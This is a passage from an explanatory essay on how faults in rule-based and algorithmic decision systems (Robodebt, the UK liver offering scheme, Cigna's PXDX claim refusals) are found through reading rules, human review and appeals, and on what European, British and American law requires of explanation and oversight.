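The student did nothing wrong but appears to owe $5,850. Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. For others, it can also miss a real overpayment. Someone on this benefit all year who earns $200 every second fortnight should lose $650 of it over the year, but their average of $100 a fortnight leads to no reduction.

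The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that the scheme's use of income averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who wrote an expert report for the commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students are especially likely to have uneven earnings because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

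Some officials foresaw the legal problem before the scheme began, so this was not a failure of comprehension in the usual sense. In January and February 2015, the Department of Social Services told the department proposing the scheme that the plan would need a change in the law, according to Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The Royal Commission found that the proposal sent to Cabinet was misleading.

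### A liver score that divides opinion

Almost everyone would recognise the fault in each of the systems above, but the United Kingdom's method of allocating livers is more controversial. Since 2018 it has used a score to offer each liver from a deceased donor to the adult on the national waiting list who is likely to benefit most. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the aims as gaining more years of life from transplanted livers and reducing deaths on the waiting list. The organisation publishes a description of the scheme and reports on its performance.

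The results have been good by some measures. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after a transplant did not worsen.

But the scheme also redirected livers from younger patients to older ones, according to *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024). *Algorithmic bias*, from agediscrimination.info, reports that patients under 60 were waiting an average of 156 days longer than older patients. This doesn't show how much of the gap the score caused, since the two groups may differ in how ill they are. Attia and colleagues' finding is more informative because it concerns a change after the scheme began. They also report that death rates became equal across age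 groups.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the scheme should achieve. Someone who wants to prevent as many deaths on the waiting list as possible may think it works well, but someone who thinks a 25-year-old has a stronger claim than a 65-year-old may disagree.

The score comes from statistical estimates, and its owners can't always predict the effect of changing them. When NHS Blood and Transplant tried to update the estimates in 2021, it got "some unexpected results" and had to investigate which patient records the model should use. It introduced new estimates in October 2022. In May 2023, after discussion by its monitoring committee, it also set the factor for whether a patient was already in hospital to zero, according to its *NLOS 90 month monitoring report*.

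### What reading the rules could have revealed

The systems with a clear fault differ in how long people took to find it, how long they took to stop it, and what kind of check would have helped.

| Case | Time until someone identified the fault | Time from then until it stopped | What would have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's formula | before the first vaccination | 3 days | applying the formula to the staff list |
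| Amiodarone alert | 3 years and 3 months | 1 day | looking up the drug's current number, or counting alerts |
| Lead test alert | unknown | unknown (850 days in total) | reading the rule, or counting alerts |
| Australian cancellations | 17 months | almost 10 months | reading the new law beside a description of the system |
| Robodebt | before it began | more than 4 years | reading the rule |

Reading the rule was enough to find the fault in Robodebt, as long as the reader knew that many people on benefits have irregular earnings. Reading would also have revealed the error in the lead test alert, because a question about smoking does not belong in a rule for two-year-olds. But somebody would have had to open that rule, one of 201, with no sign that anything was wrong. Counting alerts was easier because one set of graphs covered the entire system.

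Someone reading the amiodarone rule could not have found the fault without knowing the drug's new number, because the rule's text was the same before and after it failed. In the terms used earlier for checking rule sets, the background knowledge had changed. A review that approved the rule in 2008 would have been correct then but out of date two years later.

Data on outcomes would have been weak evidence of the problem with the Australian cancellations. An official who "may" cancel a payment can lawfully do so every time, so a record showing that every payment was cancelled would have been suspicious but not proof. Checking the software alone would not have revealed the problem either, because it did what the old law required. Only comparing the software with the new law would have shown that no official was deciding whether to cancel.

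At Stanford, a careful reader of the formula could have asked what happens to staff without a location, or noticed that the age rules favoured neither residents nor most other people in mid-career. But the hospital would have needed to calculate everybody's score to learn that only seven residents would get a dose. That test would have been easy, because the hospital knew exactly which people the formula would rank. A benefits agency doesn't know who will apply next year, and past applicants may not include the combination of circumstances that causes trouble.

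### Failures become public and successes do not

These cases are poor evidence of how often rule-based systems fail, because reporters don't write stories about alerts that appear when they should. Suppose 1,000 hospitals and agencies each use such a system, 20 of the systems have a serious fault, and reporters or investigators find ten of those 20. A reader who collects published cases will see only systems that failed, although 98% of all the systems are sound.

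The same example shows a second distortion, since half of the faulty systems never became public. David Bates, one of the researchers in the Boston study, called the known malfunctions "a tip of the iceberg sort of situation" in Health Data Management's *Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems*. The amiodarone fault was found by luck, in a demonstration that could easily have used a different drug. Known failures therefore give a minimum for the number of faults but cannot be used to estimate the share of systems that have one.

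Whether people hear about a fault also depends partly on whom it harms. Stanford's rules disadvantaged more than a thousand doctors who worked in the same place, could organise a protest and drew coverage from national newspapers. The Australian rules cut off the income of 964 unemployed people who had no reason to know about each other, and lawyers discovered the fault while working on another question.

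Some evidence shows rules working as intended, although it is less dramatic. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a pilot trial of alerts about two blood thinners that ran from August 2022 to April 2023. More than half of the alerts concerned doses of one drug that were too low. Prescribers changed the prescription in only 83 of 243 cases (34%). Every prescriber in the trial got the alerts, so we can't tell how many would have corrected the dose without one. The liver scheme is stronger evidence because researchers could compare deaths before and after it began.

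Few of the failures come with a similar comparison. When Stanford dropped its formula on the day of the protest, one doctor described "a free-for-all" in which people queued until the doses ran out. A committee or a queue can also treat people unfairly, and may leave no formula to inspect afterwards. Researchers elsewhere used Stanford's slide to criticise the age weighting within days, and doctors and researchers used the published liver data to examine what had happened to younger patients.

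Exposing a fault doesn't ensure that anyone corrects it. Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Whiteford warned about income averaging in 2017, although he thought the government "can't possibly have done that". Tribunal members rejected it in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government kept raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019.

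## What a person reviewing one decision can find

A refused applicant usually asks for a review of their own case, not of the rules. In the housing office, the case reviewer has the applicant's answers, the rules and the result. Whether the reviewer can find a mistake depends on the kind of mistake.

### Four faults in a housing decision

Suppose the council checks the rules in the order R1, R2, R3. The office has refused an applicant with a low income, small savings and no child, whose file lists them as a homeowner. No rule applies, so the default, refusal, applies. A reviewer who works through the rules again will get the same result, but the decision could still be wrong.

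The facts in the file may be wrong. If the applicant rents but a clerk ticked the wrong box, R1 should have led to a grant. Recomputing the result from the same file repeats the mistake, so the reviewer needs outside evidence, such as a lease.

Recomputing the result reveals when someone has misapplied a rule to the right facts, for example when a caseworker overlooks R1 while deciding a tenant's application by hand. Software rarely makes such mistakes because it follows the same steps every time. The main exception is a rule that programmers coded wrongly, as happened in Colorado. A reviewer can find that error by applying the published rules by hand and comparing the answer with the computer's, but not by running the program again.

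Two rules may conflict. A childless tenant with a low income and large savings gets the grant under R1, although R2 requires refusal. Applying the rules again in the same order gives the same result, so the reviewer has to read past R1 to notice the conflict. The reviewer then has to find out which rule the council wanted to take priority.

Finally, a rule may be wrong, or a necessary rule may be missing. If the applicant does own the home, the refusal follows from the rules, even though the council meant the grant to help poor households without reserves. The reviewer can discover this only if they know the purpose of the grant, and can correct it only if they have the authority to depart from the rules.

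| Fault | Does recomputing find it? | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | no | evidence from outside the file |
| Misapplied rule | yes | the facts and the rules |
| Conflicting rules | no | all the rules that apply, and their intended priority |
| Wrong or missing rule | no | the purpose of the rules, or the law behind them |

A person reviewing one decision can mistake a faulty rule for an error in that case. In the Robodebt example, averaging made a student appear to owe $5,850. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the error, but payslips would have shown that the student owed nothing. Even then, the reviewer might have recorded a mistake about one student's income instead of a faulty rule that affected everyone with irregular earnings.

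### Seeing the logic and missing the mistake

Visible rules let a reviewer recompute a result. They might also help the reviewer notice when a correctly computed result makes no sense, but in some large experiments, reviewers who could see the rules noticed this less often.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 members of the public for four experiments on estimating apartment prices in New York. Participants had the help of a simple linear model, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. One version used two features:

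price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Another version used eight. Some participants saw the model's calculation (the "clear" groups) and others saw only its predicted price (the "black-box" groups). Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same rounded predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

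In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. Four groups guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. A fifth group had no model. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model valued it at about $1.5 million because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are.

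People who saw the two-feature calculation were the best at predicting the model's output. But on the apartment with three bathrooms, the clear groups stayed closer to the inflated price than the black-box groups did. The difference was about $37,000, by a rough calculation from the published statistics. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, had the same result, as did part of the fourth. The effect in these three experiments was modest, between about 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations. On a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the clear and black-box groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price.

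The researchers suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. People who could predict the model's output had also just written down a price that was too high, and may have stuck to it. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before being introduced to the model, and the disadvantage of the clear model disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates improved, and the clear and black-box groups no longer differed significantly.

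The model's arithmetic was correct, so the fault resembles a wrong rule. Checking the calculation would only have confirmed the inflated price. The visible formula did help the researchers, who were reviewing it to find a case where it would fail. They could see that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they invented the apartment with three bathrooms. The participants were simply given that apartment and had no particular reason to doubt the formula.

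These results may not apply to written rules. A linear model requires arithmetic that R1 does not, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that the results might differ for rule lists or expert users. The third experiment suggests that reviewers should form their own view before seeing the system's answer. But a housing office reviewer who forms that view by applying the rules will just reach the same answer as the system. To find a wrong rule, the reviewer would first have to ask whether the council meant to help this household.

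A similar problem arises when people check the work of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked an agent's work using a record of its steps. With the usual long display, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy. A record of steps gives the reviewer a plausible account of where the answer came from, as a rule that applied does, but unlike a set of rules, it does not show what the program would do in other cases. Neither of these studies tested officials who review decisions for a living.

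### Reviewing 300,000 refusals in two months

Professional reviewers may also have very little time. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation of one of the largest American health insurers. Cigna had a list, called PXDX (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), of the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. In effect, the list was a set of simple rules. If a treatment did not match the patient's diagnosis, the system marked the claim for refusal, and a Cigna doctor signed the refusal.

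According to company documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

Nobody can check a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. But even a doctor who carefully compared each claim with the list would probably have found few mistakes, because the computer had already done the matching. Any mistakes were more likely to be in the facts, such as a missing diagnosis, or in the list itself. To find them, the doctor would have had to read the patient's file and judge whether this patient needed the treatment.

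Nick van Terheyden, a physician with bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for it, saying it was not "medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though only a test could have found one. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor reviewed the medical record and decided that the test was justified. Cigna eventually paid. The second Cigna doctor seems to have had access to records too, so the outcome depended on what the reviewer considered a good reason for a test as well as on the available information.

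Cigna called the investigation "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews happen after treatment, so they affect who pays, not whether the patient receives care. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, defended it on cost grounds. A full review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims, so Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay them.

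Policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The most important ruling so far is the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The court dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the terms of their insurance plans that entitled them to payment. It allowed some plaintiffs to continue with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. According to the plaintiffs, their plans promised that a medical director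 would decide whether treatment was necessary. The court rejected Cigna's argument that an algorithm could make this decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this stage the court had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish how the doctors worked.

The court also found that PXDX had not been used on the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. Cigna provided evidence of this, and the plaintiffs offered none against it. Even people who go to court over a decision may not know which process produced it. Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, both sides reported in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The trial is set for 30 November 2027, and a similar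 lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

The people who chose the rules had information that no single claim contained. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list. According to a company presentation seen by ProPublica, the change would lead Cigna to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, save about $2.4 million, and "create a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. A doctor who later signed one of these refusals would have seen a single mismatch between a procedure and a diagnosis.

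### When a required reviewer makes a faulty system look safe

Many laws and policies require a person to review automated decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that this can do more harm than good. The 41 policy documents Green examined assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which most of the research contradicts. For example, police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. Training and explicit instructions to check a system do not eliminate people's tendency to defer to it.

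Requiring a reviewer may persuade officials and the public that a system is safe to use even if reviewers can't catch its mistakes. It can also shift blame from the people who chose the system to the person who reviews its decisions. Green gives the example of a man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although by the chief's own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

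Green writes about governments, but the argument also applies to the Cigna case. Cigna defends itself partly by saying that doctors approved the refusals. If the plaintiffs are right about how little the doctors did, the signatures made the system look more careful than it was.

Green points out that even if reviewers corrected every inaccurate result, an unjust system would stay in place and become harder to criticise. Green therefore proposes that before using a system, agencies justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human review works, and obtain public approval.

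One objection is that much of Green's evidence concerns predictions. A judge who sees a risk score can't look up whether the defendant will commit a crime, but a housing reviewer can find out whether an applicant rents. Reviewers have an advantage when they can get facts that the system lacked. Green also mentions a favourable example, an evaluation of a tool that scores reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of its errors.

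Appeals also correct some decisions. Van Terheyden's appeal succeeded once an outside doctor had the time and authority to reconsider the case. Cigna says that its own doctors overturn refusals when patients provide evidence that a treatment was necessary. ProPublica later reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a member of Congress, had written to Cigna about PXDX. Her letter said that about 80% of refusals to approve certain procedures in advance were reversed, and cited this as a possible indication of how often PXDX refusals are wrong. The figure does not come from PXDX, where the rate could be very different.

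These examples support giving reviewers time, authority and outside information, but they don't show that a reviewer without those things is useful. Green accepts that better training and design could probably improve human review, but considers it an open question how much. Green also doesn't want a person involved in every decision, because too much human involvement could make the results worse when a decision needs little discretion and the system is trustworthy. This happened with ordinary apartments in the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, where people would have done better on average by copying the model's price than by adjusting it.

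### What appeals reveal when someone counts them

A successful appeal corrects one decision, but the rule that produced it will still be applied to the next case. In the Robodebt scheme, tribunal members rejected income averaging in many cases while the government continued to use it. Someone has to compare the cases to see that the errors have the same cause.

Suppose the housing office refuses 2,000 applicants in a year. The council meant to help 200 of them, who are childless homeowners with low incomes and small savings, and meant to refuse the other 1,800. The homeowners feel more strongly that the refusal is unfair, so 10% of them appeal, compared with 2% of the others.

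| Refused applicants | Refusals | Appeals | Appeal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childless homeowners with low incomes and small savings | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Everyone else | 1,800 | 36 | 2% |
| **Total** | **2,000** | **56** | **2.8%** |

If 14 reviewers share the appeals equally, each gets four, including one or two from homeowners. Every refusal follows from the rules, so a reviewer who only recomputes the results will uphold them all. The office could then report that its reviewers found no errors in 56 appeals, and readers could mistake this for evidence that the rules are sound.

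Someone who counts all the appeals together would see that the homeowners received 10% of the refusals but filed 36% of the appeals. The office received 20 appeals from them. If they were no more likely to appeal than anyone else, it would expect five or six, and 20 would be extremely unlikely.

The office would have to group the appeals by the applicants' circumstances, because grouping them by rule could hide the pattern. No rule applied to the homeowners, so they were refused by default, like applicants whose incomes are too high. A count of appeals against default refusals would include both groups.

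A rule reviewer can use appeal rates only to decide which rules to check first, because a high rate doesn't prove that a rule is wrong. Some groups get better advice than others, and people may appeal against a rule they dislike even if it does exactly what the council intended.

This method also fails if hardly anyone appeals. According to PBS News Hour, federal data show that American health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them. At that rate, the 200 homeowners would file one appeal every two and a half years. Cigna expected patients to appeal 5% of PXDX refusals, and at that rate the homeowners would file ten appeals a year. Former employees told ProPublica that many patients pay a bill rather than go through the trouble of an appeal.

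Some mistakes never lead to an appeal because they benefit the applicant, as when the childless tenant gets the grant despite large savings. The office could look for such mistakes by reviewing a random sample of grants. If 5% of grants go to people with too much in savings, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The reviewer still has to notice that R2 should have applied, and the affirmation bias found in one of the validation experiments could make that less likely.

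Software can also choose which cases a person sees. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, tested such a procedure on one task with one model. It concludes that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, though it did not test reviewers. If the housing office sent its reviewers only unusual applications, they might never see a common type of case that the rules handle badly.

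Reviewers also need someone to report to. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes how this could work for a hiring system that transcribes interviews and evaluates the applicants. The transcription software makes more errors with some applicants than others. The person handling one application can ignore the evaluation and judge the applicant independently. Someone else monitors the whole system and can stop the evaluations, while a third person checks compliance and suggests how to fix unfairness. All three report to each other. This proposal has not been tested, but the housing office could try something similar. A reviewer who has to uphold a decision to refuse a homeowner a grant could send a note to someone who can change the rules, explaining that they seem to exclude a person the grant was meant for.

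## What the law asks of explanation and review

The law largely determines how much a refused applicant or a reviewer gets to see. The housing office could publish R1 to R3, tell a refused homeowner that a tenant with the same answers would have got the grant, let an official overturn the refusal, or test the rules on all sixteen combinations of answers. It could do any one of these without the others. Most of the laws and rulings below require an explanation or a human reviewer, but few require anyone to test the rules.

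### Why a formula does not count as an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman known in court as CK a €10-a-month contract, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that made her credit look very good, but neither explained the refusal.

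A court in Vienna asked an expert what the company should give CK. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It also included scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must let them understand which of their data the system used. Sending "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the system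 even if it is complicated.

The court derived this standard from the purpose of the information, which is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. For profiling like CK's, it suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. People in the experiments described earlier often failed to find a change in the data that would alter the result, but under the court's suggestion the company would give them this information.

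For the housing grant, an explanation of this kind might be "you would have received the grant if you rented your home". An applicant who does rent would immediately know what to contest. But the sentence leaves out that having a child would also have led to a grant, and it doesn't show that R1 and R2 conflict. This explanation therefore helps much more with case review than with rule review.

Written rules may still serve as an explanation under the ruling. The housing grant's four lines might well be concise and intelligible enough by themselves, but a printout of 175 rules probably would not be.

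Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company that claims this must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A judge might therefore see the whole formula while the customer gets only an explanation of it. The court also held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

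### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The article applies to any automated processing of personal data, so it covers rules written by officials as well as models that learned from data.

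Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the CJEU first interpreted this article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA gave its scores to banks, which decided on the loans. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank or other third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract.

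Without this interpretation, a refused borrower could have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could have answered that it had not decided anything. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency, not just the lender, must now comply with Article 22. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU left the German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

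The ruling concerned a credit score, but the same reasoning could apply to a contractor that runs the housing rules and sends the council a recommendation. If caseworkers accept nearly every recommendation to refuse, the recommendation is arguably the decision, even though a caseworker signs the letter.

Article 22 protects benefit applicants less firmly than bank customers. When a company such as a bank relies on a contract or consent, it must at least offer human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. When a statute authorises the automated decision, as it may for benefits, Article 22 requires only that the statute contain "suitable measures" to protect people, and leaves lawmakers to choose them.

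### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

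EU governments resisted part of this. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, presents a compromise that keeps the prohibition but adds an explanatory passage. Under that passage, an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if it isn't the only way to decide. A lender could then use the contract exception even if its staff could read the applications.

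The governments agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), and negotiations cannot begin until it does. Rudl expected Parliament's position in February (2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The original Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026.

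### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, which had generally prohibited significant automated decisions. The new provisions took effect in February 2026 and allow such decisions on most legal grounds, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if asked.

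Under the Act, a decision is automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The government can also decide by regulation whether there is meaningful involvement in particular types of case.

This definition gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer, because the safeguards for automated decisions don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved. Whether adding one is enough depends on how strictly regulators and courts interpret "meaningful". Before the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, described its expectations in its guidance on AI and data protection. It said reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation rather than routinely apply it, consider all the available data and any additional factors,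 and have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation.

A reviewer who signs batches of refusals unread would clearly fail this test. Suppose instead that an official at the housing office works carefully through R1 to R3 for every applicant but has no power to depart from them. The official can correct a wrong fact but must otherwise reach the same result as the computer. It is unclear whether a regulator should call this review meaningful. Even a reviewer with authority and competence may miss a faulty rule, as the evidence on reviewers showed.

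### Rules written by people and the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has some of the most detailed requirements for human oversight, but they may not apply to systems like the one for the housing grant. The Act covers only "AI systems", which infer from their input how to produce an output. Recital 12, in the Act's introductory explanation, excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

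If the housing grant system did count as an AI system, it would probably be high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. The provider would have to test the system and design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much and override its output. The council would have to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Refused applicants could ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If the exclusion applies, the Act imposes none of these duties.

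The boundary of the exclusion is less clear than the recital suggests. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) apply the exclusion to systems that follow fixed, human-programmed rules without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. One example is a database query that finds everyone who bought a certain product last month. But the guidelines count "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as AI, including expert systems that draw conclusions from rules supplied by experts. They call early expert systems for medical diagnosis a prominent example, which suggests that MYCIN would count as AI. Elsewhere, they refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the ones that count as AI.

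The housing grant system seems closer to the database query, since it only compares four answers with fixed conditions. A larger benefits system might first infer that two people form a household, then that the household has a low income, and then that it qualifies. This resembles the chains of rules in an expert system, although officials may have written every rule. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges that no automatic test can determine which systems count as AI.

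Whether the Act applies also depends on where the rules came from. Suppose officials write a rule list and an algorithm such as CORELS learns an identical one from past cases. The officials' list may fall outside the Act, while the learned list probably falls within it, unless it counts as one of the very simple prediction methods that the guidelines exclude. Checking either list would take a caseworker the same effort. If a language model drafted some of the rules, it is doubtful that people alone defined them.

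The exclusion can reasonably be defended because without it, a law about AI could cover almost every office spreadsheet, and because people who write rules can at least say what they intended. But this defence depends on human-written rules producing fewer unexpected results, and the Australian cancellations and Robodebt show that such rules can do serious harm.

For now, the high-risk duties do not apply to learned systems either. In May 2026, EU governments confirmed an agreement to amend the Act, as dig.watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

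### French and Italian officials must understand their own systems

Two national rulings apply to public algorithms whether or not they count as AI. In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that let public authorities make individual decisions entirely by algorithm (decision 2018-765 DC), partly because of its safeguards. The authority must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and, on request, describe the algorithm's main features. Anyone can appeal, and the authority may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone.

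The Council added that officials must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person affected, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how it was applied to them. Officials therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval.

This requirement is stricter than a duty to send an explanation, because somebody in the authority has to understand the system first. An agency would have difficulty meeting it if only a contractor knew how the rules work. France also treats secrecy differently from the CJEU. If a French authority cannot describe an algorithm's main features without revealing a protected secret, it may not use the algorithm as the sole basis for a decision.

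Italy's education ministry used software to assign newly hired teachers to posts around the country. Some teachers complained that it had sent them far from home, to types of school they had not chosen, while colleagues with lower rankings got better posts. In April 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers in judgment 2270/2019. Nobody could explain to them why the software had assigned them these posts, and the court considered this a defect in itself.

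The court welcomed the use of software for large, routine procedures, but held that an algorithm that makes administrative decisions is a legal rule written in mathematical form. People must be able to find out who wrote it, how they developed it, how it decides, what it prioritizes and which data it uses. The authority must translate the formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can understand it. Judges must be able to review whether that rule is reasonable and lawful. The court also expected officials to keep testing and updating their algorithms.

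In a 2017 ruling on teacher transfers, an administrative court in Rome ordered the ministry to give a teachers' union the program's source code. Disclosure alone could let a programmer find out what the software did, but most teachers would still need the translation that the Council of State later required.

In December 2019, the Council of State added in judgment 8472/2019 that a person must be able to check an automated decision and confirm or reject it. It also held that a supplier's trade secrets do not justify withholding the logic. Since 2023, Italy's public procurement code has contained similar principles for automated decisions about contracts.

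### An American court examines the formula itself

In the American case *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the court went further and considered whether a formula worked. Idaho used the formula to set individual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Many of these adults found that their budgets had fallen sharply and could not learn why. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret.

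The US Constitution forbids states from taking away such benefits without due process, which generally includes adequate notice and a fair chance to object. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld an order that protected people's budgets because the state's notices had not properly explained the cuts.

After the plaintiffs obtained the formula, they were able to have experts examine it. Richard Eppink, one of their lawyers, told the American Civil Liberties Union in 2017 that the state had discarded two-thirds of its records before deriving the formula, because of data entry errors and figures that made no sense. In March 2016, a federal district court ruled that using the formula to set budgets was arbitrary and violated due process because the formula was so unreliable. The court required regular testing and a better appeals process. The parties settled in January 2017, and Idaho agreed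 to develop a new method.

Even if the state's notices had clearly explained how the formula calculated each person's budget, the budgets would still have been wrong. An individual appeal could have raised one person's budget but would probably not have revealed that the data behind the formula were bad. The plaintiffs found this out because they sued as a group and had access to the formula, the records and statistical experts.

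The 2016 ruling has limits as a precedent. It comes from a district court, so other courts do not have to follow it. It also concerned a statistical formula, whose estimates experts can compare with the actual cost of people's care. The housing rules have no such benchmark, so a court would have to compare them with the law or the council's stated purpose.

### Comparing the demands

| Law or ruling | Disclosure of the rules | Intelligible explanation | Capable reviewer | Test of the rules |
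|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, including the CJEU's rulings | not in full; protected details go to an authority or court | yes | human intervention, if the decision relies on a contract or consent | no general duty |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | not in full | information about the decision | human intervention on request | no |
| AI Act, for high-risk systems | instructions for the organisation using the system | yes | yes | yes |
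| French Constitutional Council, 2018 | main features, on request | yes, in detail | yes, on appeal | no, but officials must control changes |
| Italian Council of State, 2019 | yes | yes, as a legal rule | yes, including a judge | expects continuing tests |
| *K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2016 | enough to challenge the result | reasons for a budget cut | yes, on appeal | yes |

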